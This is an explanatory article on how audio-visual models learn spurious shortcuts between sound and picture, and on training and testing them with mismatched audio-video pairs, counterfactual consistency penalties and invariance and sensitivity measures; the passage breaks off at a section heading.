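# Spurious correlations between sound and image in audio-visual learning, and training on mismatched pairs

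## Why sound and image agree in video data, and when relying on that is an error

Audio-visual learning is the branch of machine learning in which models learn from recordings that have both picture and sound. These models recognise events in a clip, answer questions about it, find sounds that go with an image, or produce a soundtrack for silent footage. Most of the training material is ordinary video, in which sound and picture usually agree. If there is barking on the soundtrack, there is probably a dog in shot. Engineers depend on that agreement, but it also lets a model answer a question about the sound from the picture alone and still be right most of the time. A model that does this is using a cross-modal shortcut, a rule that predicts something about one modality (one kind of input, here audio or video) from the other because the two usually occur together in the training data. Researchers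 find these shortcuts, and train models not to use them, by putting the sound of one recording over the picture of another.

### Recordings as free supervision

Supervised learning normally needs labels written by people, but video makes it possible to train without them. In *Look, Listen and Learn*, Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017) trained an image network and a sound network on 400,000 unlabelled Flickr videos to decide whether a single frame and one second of audio belonged together. Half the pairs were matched, with the frame and audio taken from the same moment of the same video, and the rest were mismatched, with the frame and audio taken from different videos. Whoever assembles the pairs already knows which ones match, so nobody has to label them by hand.

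The combined network got 78% of these decisions right, where guessing gives 50%, and people scored only a few points higher in informal tests. A simple classifier using its audio features also sorted everyday noises into 50 classes with 79.3% accuracy, close to the 81.3% that people reach. Arandjelović and Zisserman say the method works because sound and image have a common cause, as when the fingers seen moving on a piano keyboard also produce the notes. A network shown many violins with violin music, and hardly any with barking, can learn what a violin looks and sounds like.

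The term "mismatched pair" also covers a video whose own audio has been shifted in time. A pair is called "matched" because of where its sound and image came from, but the two may still be unrelated. Camera operators talk over the action, editors lay music over snow shovelling, and some YouTube clips consist of a song and a still of the album cover. *MMAudio* (Cheng, Ishii and colleagues, 2024) reports speech or music in 82.48% of the videos in AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips. Much of that speech comes from a face on screen, so the figure doesn't measure disagreement, but it suggests how often a voice or a song could be covering the sound of the visible event.

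### Three kinds of model

Encoders trained to match audio with video build directly on that experiment. An encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A follow-up paper, *Objects that Sound* (Arandjelović and Zisserman, 2017), used one encoder to turn a frame into 128 numbers and another to turn a second of audio into 128 more, then judged whether the two matched using only the distance between the lists. Training reduces this distance for matched pairs and increases it for mismatched pairs. Afterwards, a photograph of a violin can be used to find recordings of violins. *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (Vyas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea at a far larger scale, training encoders at Meta on roughly 100 million audio-video pairs with machine-written captions. Existing programs for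 describing audio were weak, so the audio captions drew partly on a description of the picture. This improved the captions, but it also means that information from the picture can enter a label that is supposed to describe the audio.

Audio-visual language models, also called omni-modal models, take a video and a text question and write an answer. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) describes how they are usually built. A video encoder and an audio encoder each produce embeddings. Small learned components called projection layers convert these into a form that a language model accepts as input, and the language model processes them together with the question. A recent example, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), has hundreds of billions of parameters and was trained on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. It interleaves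 audio and video in one sequence, with written timestamps to keep them aligned. Nothing in such a sequence restricts the model to the audio when the question is about sound, so a model that answers from the audio must have learned to do so.

Video-to-audio generators must produce sound from video that has no soundtrack. The survey *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026) describes the model as learning p(*a* | *v*), the probability of an audio signal *a* given a video *v*. From silent footage of a person walking on gravel, it should produce footsteps timed to the frames in which a foot meets the ground. Cheng and colleagues built a generator that starts with random noise and moves it step by step toward a sound that fits the video. They trained it on about 500 hours of video and about 7,700 hours of audio with text descriptions but no video. The sound must suit the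 scene and be synchronized with it, since people can notice an offset as small as 25 milliseconds. The model has to predict the sound from the picture, so the error here is using the wrong feature of the picture, such as an object's colour when its motion should determine the sound.

### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Reliance on spurious correlations is a general problem that also occurs in networks trained only on images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the stars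 and moons could also appear in each other's corners, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position.

At least three rules fit those training images equally well, because the shapes can be classified by outline, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Outline is the intended rule only because people chose it. Models trained on real data also learn unintended rules. Image classifiers have missed cows on beaches because most cows in their training photographs stood on grass. One system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. It did much worse on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data.

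The grass and the metal token are spurious cues, but the usual statistical meaning of "spurious" is too broad for video. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes that meaning, in which a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other. Tides and moonlight are an example. Both follow the phase of the moon, and changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the relationship is stable and can be used for prediction. Under a strict reading of this definition, nearly every link between picture and soundtrack in a recording would be spurious, since the image of a piano does not cause the notes on the track, and free supervision would consist almost entirely of spurious correlations.

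In machine learning, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) offers a practical check, which is to change something that should not matter and see whether the prediction changes. Combining the two, we can call a correlation spurious for a task if it would fail under a change that the model should withstand. For example, the correlation between cellos on screen and cello music is good evidence for a program that proposes soundtracks for silent film, but it is spurious for a program that must report what is on an existing track, because anyone can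 replace the track, which changes the right answer but not the picture.

Sound and image come to be correlated in at least three ways, and they call for different responses.

Sound and image agree most dependably when one event causes both. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) gives the example of a cup hitting the floor, which produces both a visible impact and an audible one. A generator should learn this connection, but a model that answers questions about the audio should not rely on it, because the audio track may not contain the sound the event made. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a skateboarder crashing onto concrete, where models may report a heavy thud whether or not the audio contains one.

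Police cars often drive without a siren, but the clips that people film and upload presumably favour the ones on a call, so police cars and sirens are correlated in the data. Baid and colleagues give an example of a model reporting a siren for a silent police car. This is a video-driven audio hallucination, a report of a sound that the picture suggests but the audio does not contain. A generator can also err by adding a siren to a patrol car that is merely passing. Xu and colleagues point to similar regularities in appearance, such as a material that nearly always has the same texture. They call this kind of visual property a nuisance, meaning that it does not affect the sound but tends to accompany events that do.

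Assembling a dataset, including making mismatched pairs, can introduce artefacts that exist only in that dataset. Arandjelović and Zisserman describe an example in *Objects that Sound*. Their videos ran at 25 frames a second, and in matched pairs they centred each second of audio on a frame, so its midpoint always fell on a multiple of 0.04 seconds. In carelessly made mismatched pairs, the audio could start anywhere. The network could apparently detect the difference, probably from faint traces of compression or resampling. It reached 87.6% accuracy on the matching task with this flaw and 81.9% after they removed it, but the flawed version was consistently 1–2% worse at retrieving sounds and images. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports a similar problem in FakeAVCeleb, a dataset for detecting faked video. Every type of clip with fake audio begins with a short silence that real clips lack, and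 detectors trained on labelled fakes use the silence to tell them apart.

Careful preparation can remove correlations introduced when a dataset was assembled. More varied footage might weaken patterns particular to the data, though Geirhos and colleagues warn that shortcut opportunities do not disappear just because a dataset grows. More footage does not weaken a correlation that comes from a common cause, because every new recording of a falling cup will include the sound of the crash unless someone removes it.

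### A cello on screen while a trumpet plays

In an example from *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026), a video shows a cello while the soundtrack is a trumpet. When asked about the sound, the model describes a cello.

Whether this is an error depends on which stream the question is about. The designated modality is the stream that a question or task says the answer must come from. "Is there a cello sound?" designates the audio, "Is there a cello in the entire video?" designates the picture, and a question about whether the cello in the video is always playing designates both. When a question designates only one stream, the other should not influence the answer. This requirement can be stated exactly as an invariance.

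A model could use either of two simple rules to answer the question "Which instrument can be heard?" It could name the instrument on the soundtrack or the one in the picture.

| Picture | Sound | Correct answer | Rule that uses the sound | Rule that uses the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | Cello | Cello | Cello | Cello |
| Trumpet | Trumpet | Trumpet | Trumpet | Trumpet |
| Cello | Trumpet | Trumpet | Trumpet | Cello |
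| Trumpet | Cello | Cello | Cello | Trumpet |

Both rules are always right on the two matched rows, so a test made up of matched clips cannot separate them, whether it has 200 clips or 20,000. On the mismatched rows, only the rule that uses the sound is right. Accuracy on matched pairs therefore cannot show which stream a model used.

A test on matched clips can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a model can identify the instrument from the sound in 85 of 100 matched clips and from the picture in 95. A version that relies on the picture scores ten points higher, so a developer who compares the two scores will prefer it, although the model was supposed to use the sound. Ma and Lin make a similar point about training by reward, where an answer taken from the image earns the same reward as one taken from the audio. Wen and colleagues compare such models to Clever Hans, the horse that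 seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the posture of the people around it. Common tests don't expose the models' shortcut because they preserve the correlations that make it work.

Corrupted inputs give weaker evidence than mismatched pairs. In a corrupted input, noise, blur or masking has damaged the audio or the video, or one of them is missing, but nothing has been added that contradicts the other stream. If noise is added to the soundtrack of a real cello recording, what remains of the sound still supports "cello", as does the picture, so the two rules still agree. Baid and colleagues make this objection to training on noisy inputs, which stay broadly in line with the original video. If a model still reports a cello when the audio is removed entirely, the picture is enough to produce the answer, but this doesn't show which stream would determine the answer if both were present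 and disagreed.

Not every mismatched pair forces a model to choose between sound and image. If the sound of one cello recording is placed over the picture of another, both streams still support the same answer about which instrument is playing. Shifting a cello track by two seconds changes the answer only to questions about timing. The informative inputs are conflict cases, in which audio and video support different answers to the question being asked. Ma and Lin note that natural data rarely contain conflict cases, so they make their own by taking two real clips that share a question but have different answers and swapping their sound.

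## How training on matched pairs produces a shortcut

A score on matched clips, including the training error, does not show which cue a model used. Ordinary training therefore does nothing to steer a model away from a shortcut that works on all of its data. Xu and colleagues describe this problem in models that predict sound from video, where the shortcut is a visual feature such as colour. They wrote down a causal model small enough to work through by hand, then ran experiments on data they constructed.

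### Event, scene and nuisance

The causal model describes a clip with five quantities. The event *e* is what happens: a cup falls to the floor, or someone sets it down gently. The scene *s* covers circumstances that change how the event sounds, such as the distance to the microphone. The nuisance *n* is some aspect of appearance, such as the cup's colour. Together these produce the video *v* and the audio *a*:

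*v* = *g*(*e*, *n*) + noise

*a* = *h*(*e*, *s*) + noise

The function *g* turns an event and an appearance into a picture, and *h* turns an event and a scene into a sound. The nuisance *n* does not enter the equation for the audio *a*, so *a* is independent of *n* for a given event and scene. A red cup and a blue cup that fall in the same way at the same distance make the same range of sounds.

That independence is an empirical assumption and can be false. Xu and colleagues list material among their nuisances, but a steel cup and a plastic cup sound different when they fall, so colour is a safer example.

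In this setting, confounding is a correlation in the training data between the nuisance and the event. A number ρ (rho) sets its strength. With probability ρ, a clip gets the colour that goes with its event; otherwise it gets a random colour. At ρ = 1, every falling cup is red and every cup set down gently is blue.

### Equal error in training, unequal error afterwards

Write μ(*e*, *s*) for the average sound that event *e* makes in scene *s*. The causal predictor works out the event from the video and outputs μ(*e*, *s*). No predictor has a lower squared error, because the error of any predictor *f* that receives the video and the scene splits into two parts:

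E‖*f* − *a*‖² = E‖*f* − μ(*e*, *s*)‖² + E‖*a* − μ(*e*, *s*)‖²

The last term is random variation in the sound itself, which no predictor can remove. Multiplying out the square also gives a cross term, but it averages to zero because the colour carries no further information about the sound once we know the event and the scene.

Now suppose the confounding is perfect, so that each event has its own colour, *n* = π(*e*), and the event can be recovered from the colour as π⁻¹(*n*). The shortcut predictor outputs μ(π⁻¹(*n*), *s*). Because π⁻¹(*n*) equals *e* in every training clip, the shortcut predictor and the causal predictor give the same output on every clip, and both reach the lowest possible training error. Training on more clips of the same kind would not distinguish the two predictors.

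They come apart when the colours are random. Let *e*′ be the event that a clip's colour would have indicated in training. It now has nothing to do with the event that took place, and the shortcut predictor's extra error is

E‖μ(*e*′, *s*) − μ(*e*, *s*)‖²

This is the average squared difference between the sounds of two events drawn independently. Xu and colleagues' formula gives twice the variance in the audio that the event explains, provided event and scene are independent, as they are in the experiments. They describe the result as exactly that variance, without the factor of two.

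The factor of two shows up in a small example with two equally likely events, one with loudness 0 and the other with loudness 1. A model that ignores the video and always outputs 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, which is the variance. Once the correlation breaks, the shortcut predictor picks the wrong event half the time and is off by 1 when it does, so its average squared error is 0.5, twice that of the model that ignores the video.

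### How complete the correlation has to be

The derivation covers only perfect confounding. To study weaker confounding, Xu and colleagues generated artificial clips using eight events and eight appearances. Each clip consisted of 32 numbers for the video and 16 for the audio. They trained a small network, which they call the direct model, to predict the audio from the whole video. They tested it on data with the same correlation as the training data and on decoupled data, in which the appearance is random. The network trained on batches of 256 clips, so ρ determines how many clips in a typical batch break the pattern.

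| ρ | Clips per batch that break the pattern | Error, same correlation as in training | Error, decoupled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 112 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| 0.80 | 45 | 0.0012 | 0.0017 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 0.0011 | 0.0026 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.1816 |

Eleven exceptions in a batch are enough to keep the error on decoupled data at 0.0026. With none, the error is seventy times higher. The model trained with no exceptions also has the lowest error on data like the training data, so here too the worst model would rank first on a matched test.

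Exceptions take time to reduce the error. In a separate set of runs at ρ = 0.99, where about two clips per batch broke the pattern, the error on decoupled data was 0.0519 after 400 training steps, 0.0216 after 1,500 and 0.0015 after 6,000. At ρ = 1, where no clips broke the pattern, it rose from 0.1046 to 0.1131 to 0.1320. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer training entrenches the shortcut when there are no exceptions. That may be right, but the main experiment gave an error of 0.1816 after 3,000 steps, so the two sets of runs differ by more than the whole rise. It is safer to conclude only that longer training does not help without exceptions. Enlarging the network from 2,700 parameters to 1.1 million did not help either, as the error went from 0.173 to 0.184.

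Few correlations in real video hold without exception, but exceptions help a model only with the events they concern. In another experiment, four of the eight events always had their own appearance and the other four had random ones. The correlation across the whole dataset was far from perfect, but the direct model's median error on decoupled data was 0.0488 for the confounded events and 0.0012 for the rest. By the same logic, no amount of footage of silent police cars would keep a model from learning that red cups always land with a crash. A dataset's average correlation is therefore a poor measure of the problem, which depends on whether each event sometimes occurs with an unusual appearance. Nobody has established how many events in real audio-visual collections lack such exceptions.

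### The easier cue tends to win

Under perfect confounding, both predictors give the same training error. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it indicates the correct output, from its availability, which covers the other factors that make a model more likely to use it than the statistics alone would suggest. Event and colour are equally predictive when ρ = 1, so which one a network learns depends on their availability.

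In the experiments above, Xu and colleagues made the event harder to read from the video than the nuisance, giving the event a signal strength of 0.6 and the nuisance a strength of 1. They then varied the event's strength while keeping ρ at 1. The direct model's error on decoupled data fell smoothly from 0.2632 at a strength of 0.2 to 0.0027 at a strength of 4. So a model trained on perfectly confounded data can still learn the right rule if the event is clear enough in the video, even though the training error doesn't require it to.

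A test with moving digits gave the same result on images. Handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset drifted across the frame in one of eight directions. The direction determined the sound, and in training each direction had its own colour. The starting position was random, so a model had to compare frames to find the direction, but any single frame showed the colour. When the digits moved a long way through clean frames, the direct model stayed at 100% accuracy on decoupled clips. When they moved only a short way through noisy frames, its accuracy fell to 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Such shortcuts are therefore most likely when the event is hard to see, such as a light tap, but the object is in full view.

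Models can still learn an easy cue when blur or noise makes it harder to see. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports experiments on this with still images, where the shortcut was texture. Models often learned the shortcut even from degraded images, as long as texture still predicted the label. They relied on texture less when it was visible but predicted the label less well early in training. However, later fine-tuning on images rich in the shortcut could quickly reverse this improvement. For audio-visual models, this suggests that breaking the correlation only at the start of training will not protect a model that later trains on ordinary video.

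### Why a shared code does not remove the shortcut

Some recent generators produce sound and picture together and align both to a shared internal representation, partly to avoid spurious links between the two. If that representation holds only what sound and picture have in common, it should include the event and leave out the colour.

Under perfect confounding, however, the sound and the image also share information about the colour. Suppose a bottleneck forces the model to compress the video into a short code before predicting the sound. Specifying one of eight equally likely events takes three bits, and so does specifying one of eight colours. A code that stores the colour is as short as one that stores the event and predicts the sound equally well on the training data, so neither compression nor accuracy favours storing the event.

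Splitting the code into a shared part, which generates the audio, and a private part, which holds whatever else the video contains, has the same problem. The model can put the colour in the shared part and the event in the private part and still reproduce all of its training data. Xu and colleagues tried these designs on rendered images of coloured shapes, where the arrangement of the shapes determined the sound. The error on decoupled data was 1.042 for the direct model, 1.155 for the bottleneck and 1.119 for the split code, so the bottleneck and split code did, if anything, slightly worse.

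They also built a small imitation of the generators that motivated the test. It had to produce the audio and reconstruct the video from a single code. Reconstructing the video requires the colour, so the code must contain the colour, and the audio branch can use it. On the eight-event data the error was 0.1515, compared with 0.1816 for the direct model. The imitation is far smaller than a real joint generator, and the mathematics shows only that a shared code does not rule out the shortcut. A full-size model with such a code might still learn the event, for instance because the event is easy to see.

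### Changing the colour and keeping the sound

If architecture cannot exclude the shortcut, the training data or the objective has to. The approach that Xu and colleagues call counterfactual consistency takes a training video *v*, changes only the nuisance to produce a second video *v*′, and penalises the model if its output changes:

loss = E‖*f*(*v*, *s*) − *a*‖² + λ E‖*f*(*v*, *s*) − *f*(*v*′, *s*)‖²

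The first term is the usual prediction error. The second is a penalty that is zero exactly when changing the nuisance never changes the output, a property known as counterfactual invariance. The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight. In the example, *v*′ is the same fall of the same cup in a different colour, so a model that predicts a crash from the red cup must predict the same crash from the blue one to avoid the penalty.

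Xu and colleagues prove that the causal predictor has the lowest training error among all predictors with this invariance, and the lowest error on decoupled data of any predictor, invariant or not. An invariant predictor's output depends only on the event and the scene, which have the same distribution in the training data and the decoupled data, so its error is the same on both. The split of the error given earlier shows that this error is lowest when the output is μ(*e*, *s*). Conversely, decoupled data contain every combination of event and colour, so a predictor that is optimal there must output μ(*e*, *s*) whatever the colour, and so must be invariant.

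The theorem needs several strong assumptions:

- The sound really does not depend on the nuisance.
- The video determines both the event and the nuisance.
- Someone knows what the nuisance is and can change it without disturbing the event.
- The changes cover every nuisance that is confounded with the event.
- The model is flexible enough to represent the causal predictor, and training finds it.

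Xu and colleagues concede that under these assumptions the result is "close to a definitional consequence". A predictor that is not allowed to use the colour can only use the event and the scene. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it gives no guarantee for a particular dataset or value of λ. It is useful in practice because it replaces a vague worry about shortcuts with a condition that one can check.

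On the artificial data, the penalty worked about as well as it could, keeping the error on decoupled data at 0.0020 or 0.0021 at every value of ρ, including 1. It also raised the error on data like the training data, from 0.0010 to 0.0019 at ρ = 1. Values of λ from 0.1 to 10 all removed most of the shortcut.

A more lifelike test used Colored-MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits. Each digit was paired with a synthetic instrument tone, with neighbouring digits a semitone apart, and in training each digit always had its own colour. A frozen image network, trained earlier on photographs, supplied the visual features, and Xu and colleagues trained only a small component that turned these into a spectrogram, which shows the frequencies present over time. They scored an output as correct if it was closest to the right digit's tone. The direct model was right every time on digits in their usual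 colours, but only 16.0% of the time when the colours were random, compared with 10% for guessing. When it was wrong, it followed the shortcut and played the tone of the digit that normally had that colour. With the consistency penalty, accuracy on randomly coloured digits was 93.0%. On digits in their usual colours, accuracy dropped only from 100% to 98%, but the spectrogram error rose from 0.001 to 0.037, so the tones were recognisable but less exact.

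A simpler way to use the recoloured video is to add it to the training set with the original sound as its label. When every clip had a sound, this supervised augmentation gave an error of 0.0012 on decoupled data, compared with 0.0011 for the consistency penalty, so Xu and colleagues do not present the penalty as their contribution. A clear difference appeared only when they withheld most of the sounds. With 2% of clips labelled, augmentation had an error of 0.0055 and consistency 0.0036, because the penalty compares two of the model's outputs and doesn't require the true sound. This advantage could matter for silent footage, or where an editor has replaced the original sound with music.

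In their interpretation, methods that intervene on the nuisance succeed and methods that reshape the model's internal representation fail. The division is less clean in one of their own comparisons, where they applied the consistency penalty to the representation instead of the output, which still requires recolouring the clip. The error was 0.0140, twelve times higher than with the penalty on the output, but thirteen times lower than with no intervention. In another comparison, the error was 0.0827 when the penalty acted on the first layer and 0.0018 when it acted on the third. Applying the penalty to later layers therefore also removed most of the shortcut, although only a penalty on the output removed it completely.

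Generating a sound is also harder than predicting an average one, because a generator must draw a single plausible sound from many. Xu and colleagues sketch an extension of the theorem to generators and report a small experiment. They trained a flow-matching generator, which turns random noise into a sound step by step, on the eight-event data at ρ = 1. It produced the right event's sound every time while the correlation held, but 13% of the time on decoupled data, where guessing gives 12.5%. Adding the consistency penalty raised accuracy on decoupled data to 100%.

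### Nuisances that nobody has listed

Recolouring works because the experimenters knew that colour was the problem. A real clip also has a background, a camera angle, lighting and surface textures, any of which may be correlated with the event. If a developer randomises the colour but every falling cup in the data lands on a tiled floor, a model can still identify the event from the tiles in every training clip, and the derivation applies to the tiles as it did to the colour.

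In an experiment where each of three nuisances fully determined the event in training, varying only some of them did not reduce the error on decoupled data. The error was 0.1597 with no intervention, 0.1710 with one nuisance varied, 0.2005 with two, and 0.0001 with all three. The slight rise with one or two varied suggests that the model relied more heavily on the remaining shortcuts.

This all-or-nothing pattern depends on each nuisance predicting the event perfectly. When each one indicated the event with probability 0.8, the error was 0.0040 with no intervention, 0.0005 after varying one nuisance and 0.0002 after varying two. Varying only some of the nuisances therefore helps with ordinary, imperfect correlations, but does almost nothing if a perfect one is left unvaried.

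Some existing methods do not require anyone to specify the nuisance variable. They train on several datasets in which the correlation differs, to find a rule that works in all of them. Xu and colleagues gave three such methods two datasets with different pairings of colour and event. Their errors on decoupled data were around 0.08, about the same as for ordinary training, compared with 0.0010 for the consistency penalty. However, ordinary training also had an error of around 0.08 on data like its own, eighty times higher than in the other experiments, so the networks had not fitted even their training data. This weakens the comparison as evidence against the three methods. They might do better with more varied datasets, but someone would have to collect those.

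All of these numbers come from constructed data. Even in Colored-MNIST, the tones are synthetic and the experimenters chose the colours, because measuring a shortcut this way requires knowing what the nuisance is. The derivations hold for any data that meet their assumptions, but the experiments cannot establish how often real recordings do. Xu and colleagues also tested the real generator MMAudio, but did not isolate a colour shortcut. They regard finding unknown nuisances as the central open problem for their approach.

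The problem is easier in one respect when a model answers questions about a soundtrack, because the whole picture is a nuisance and a developer can replace it with one from another recording without listing its contents. A generator needs the picture because it shows the event, but the same frames also show the colour and the tiles, so someone has to distinguish the event from these details before changing anything.

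### Two pressures in large models

Audio-visual language models train on real recordings, where nobody can set ρ. Even so, two features of how developers build and train them favor the shortcut that the causal model predicts.

One is that their vision encoders are better than their audio encoders. Baid and colleagues point out that vision encoders have had much larger datasets and stronger supervision, which makes the visual cue more available. When they gave a model more frames of a video, its accuracy on questions about the sound fell from 76.8% to 74.0%. The drop is small, but extra visual information should not have lowered accuracy at all. Adding the audio, by contrast, raised accuracy on questions about the picture from 61.5% to 77.2%.

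Benchmarks confirm the imbalance, though they measure general ability rather than shortcuts. *AVI-Bench* (2026) compared models built from different parts. A newer audio encoder raised scores on the first of the benchmark's four levels from 22.35 to 29.87 with one language model and from 23.88 to 30.92 with another, while a better vision encoder raised them only modestly. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, found that open models scored roughly 5 to 35 percentage points lower on audio tasks than on the corresponding image tasks.

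However, a weak audio encoder cannot be the whole explanation. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, describe 250 ordinary clips and 250 with another clip's soundtrack. A second language model graded how faithfully the descriptions reported the sound, and the average was 60% on matched clips and 23% on mismatched ones. The researchers then converted the model's internal representations of the audio into words, layer by layer, and found terms that fitted the soundtrack, such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard". These words scored 61.4%, even though the finished descriptions often left the sounds out.

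The two grades are not strictly comparable, since a sound can more easily turn up somewhere in a long list of decoded words than appear correctly in a sentence. But an intervention supports the same conclusion. When Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the model's access to the video in its last layers, its descriptions of mismatched soundtracks improved by about half. Information about the sound had reached the language model, but the video was preventing the model from using it in the answer.

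Selvakumar and colleagues trace the habit to training. Many audio-visual models start from a model that handles only images and text, or learn from data made mostly for such models. The researchers gave a vision-only relative of Qwen2.5-Omni the same videos and the words that Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far, then checked how it ranked the next word. About 85% of the words describing sounds were among its top three choices. This figure probably overstates how little the audio contributed, because half of the clips were matched, which made the picture a fair guide to the sound, and the words already written could have given the vision-only model information from the audio. Still, a model with no audio input predicted much of the description of sound, as one would expect if training had seldom required the full model to use the audio.

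Reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model generate answers and reward the correct ones, leaves the shortcut in place just as equal training error does. A correct answer earns the full reward even when the model takes it from the picture. Ma and Lin found that training with rewards for accuracy and format alone increased the image's effect on answers about sound by roughly twice as much as it increased the audio's effect, although the image's share of the total effect barely changed.

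A correct answer may not even depend on the recording. *Omni-R1* (Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of training to reach the best results then reported on two tests of audio understanding. Running the models with and without the audio showed that much of the improvement came from better reasoning about the text of the questions. Fine-tuning on a text-only dataset also raised performance on audio questions. Rewards can still improve listening when the answer has to come from the audio. In *Omni-Persona*, they raised recall on the audio tasks by 10.0 and 9.1 points for two Qwen models, more than on the image tasks.

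## Invariance and sensitivity, and how to measure both

Accuracy and reward cannot show whether a model used the sound or the image, so a test has to change one of them and compare the answers. If the question is about the sound, replacing the image should not change the answer (invariance), and replacing the sound should change it whenever the correct answer changes (sensitivity).

### The two requirements

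Ma and Lin state invariance as a condition on the model's probabilities. For a question *q* about the sound, with audio *a* and picture *v*, the condition is

*p*(*y* | *q*, *a*, *v*) = *p*(*y* | *q*, *a*, *v*′) for every answer *y* and every picture *v*′

For a question about the picture, the roles of the two streams are reversed. The condition is strict because it covers every possible replacement, including pictures that contradict the sound, and applies to the probabilities as well as the final answer. A model asked about the sound violates it if it still answers "trumpet" but becomes less confident when a cello appears on screen.

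Sensitivity must be defined in terms of correct answers. Let *c*(*q*, *a*) be the correct answer to question *q* when the audio is *a*. If we replace *a* with a recording *a*′ that changes the correct answer, the model's answer must change from *c*(*q*, *a*) to *c*(*q*, *a*′).

A model can easily meet either requirement without the other. A model that answers "cello" to every input is perfectly invariant. If we measured sensitivity only by how much the output changes, a model whose output changed with every difference between files, relevant or not, would score very well.

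Some researchers measure sensitivity only by how much the output changes. In *MoD-DPO*, Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026) use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For a question about the picture, their training method keeps the divergence small when they corrupt the audio and makes it large when they corrupt the video. They write that the output should shift "appropriately", but the divergence doesn't measure whether the new answer is correct. If a trumpet replaces a cello and the model switches from "cello" to "drum", the divergence can be as large as for a switch to "trumpet". A separate term in their method supplies the correct answers.

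Invariance also links accuracy on matched clips to accuracy on mismatched ones. If a model is invariant to the picture and answers every matched clip correctly, it will also be correct when the sound of clip B plays over the picture of clip A, because it gives the same answer as it did for clip B with its own picture. An invariant model that does well on matched clips must therefore be sensitive to the sound. If accuracy on questions about the sound drops when only the pictures change, the model is not invariant.

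The reverse does not hold, because changes can cancel out. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 50 clips out of 100. After we replace the pictures, 25 of those answers become "no" and 25 of the others become "yes". The share of "yes" answers is still 50%, although half of the individual answers depended on the picture. For this reason, *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* defines invariance input by input and treats statistical independence between the output and the irrelevant factor as a weaker sign of it. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, shows that a model can satisfy such independence and still depart from invariance by any amount.

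In many fields researchers have to rely on the weaker sign because they can't observe the alternative case, such as the review a customer would have written in a worse mood. With video, an experimenter can replace the sound or the image and make the comparison directly.

### Noise, timing and balance

Robustness to noise concerns damage to the stream the question is about, whereas invariance concerns changes to the other stream. A model is robust if it still recognises a cello when there is traffic noise in the recording. A model that takes its answers only from the picture is perfectly robust to noise in the audio, but this is a fault when the questions are about the sound.

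Poor robustness can also be mistaken for reliance on a shortcut. When Xu and colleagues edited videos in ways that should not have affected the sound, the output of the generator MMAudio changed considerably. But generic noise in the video also disturbed the output, so they concluded that the generator was brittle in general and did not claim that it relied on colour. Because a lack of invariance does not show what caused it, a test of one nuisance needs a control edit of similar size that is unrelated to that nuisance.

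A model can also be good at synchronisation, meaning it can tell whether sound and picture line up in time, and still answer from the wrong stream. It might correctly report that a trumpet recording does not belong to the cello on screen, then name the cello when asked which instrument is audible. This can happen because the model can detect a mismatch by comparing the two streams, without having to choose which one to answer from.

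A model should use the question to determine which stream to answer from, sound or picture, and the other stream should have no effect on the answer. A model on which both streams have the same effect is therefore far from the ideal, and one with a fixed preference for either stream will fail on questions about the other.

### Three clips

The table applies the requirements to three cases.

| Clip | Question | Correct answer | A change that should not affect the answer | A change that should |
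|---|---|---|---|---|
| A police car drives past without its siren | Is there a siren on the soundtrack? | No | Show an empty street instead | Add a siren to the audio |
| A narrator talks over a shot of an empty room | Is anyone speaking? | Yes | Show a person with a closed mouth | Remove the voice |
| A cellist stops playing halfway through | Is the cello in the video always playing? | No | None of these replacements is guaranteed to be harmless | Use a recording of the cellist playing throughout |

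The police car is the simplest case, because the soundtrack settles the question and the picture only makes one answer more plausible.

In the narrator example, which stream matters depends on how the question is worded. "Is anyone speaking?" is about the audio, while "Is there a person in shot?" is about the picture, so its answer is no however clear the voice is. "Is the person on screen speaking?" needs both streams. The same clip can therefore require invariance to the picture for one question and sensitivity to it for another. The boundary is also less sharp than in the formula, since a voice is some evidence that a person is nearby. Chaubey and colleagues give the example of a bark that helps confirm a visible dog, and for this reason they weight invariance less than sensitivity in training.

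The cello question depends on both sound and image, so there is no irrelevant stream to which the model's answer should be invariant. The answer should still be sensitive to the combination of the two. This makes mismatched pairs hard to use. If we combine the picture of one performance with the sound of another, the correct answer may differ from the answers for both originals, and someone would have to examine the new clip to determine it. Ma and Lin leave such combinations unlabeled and measure invariance only on questions about a single stream.

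### Four combinations of two samples

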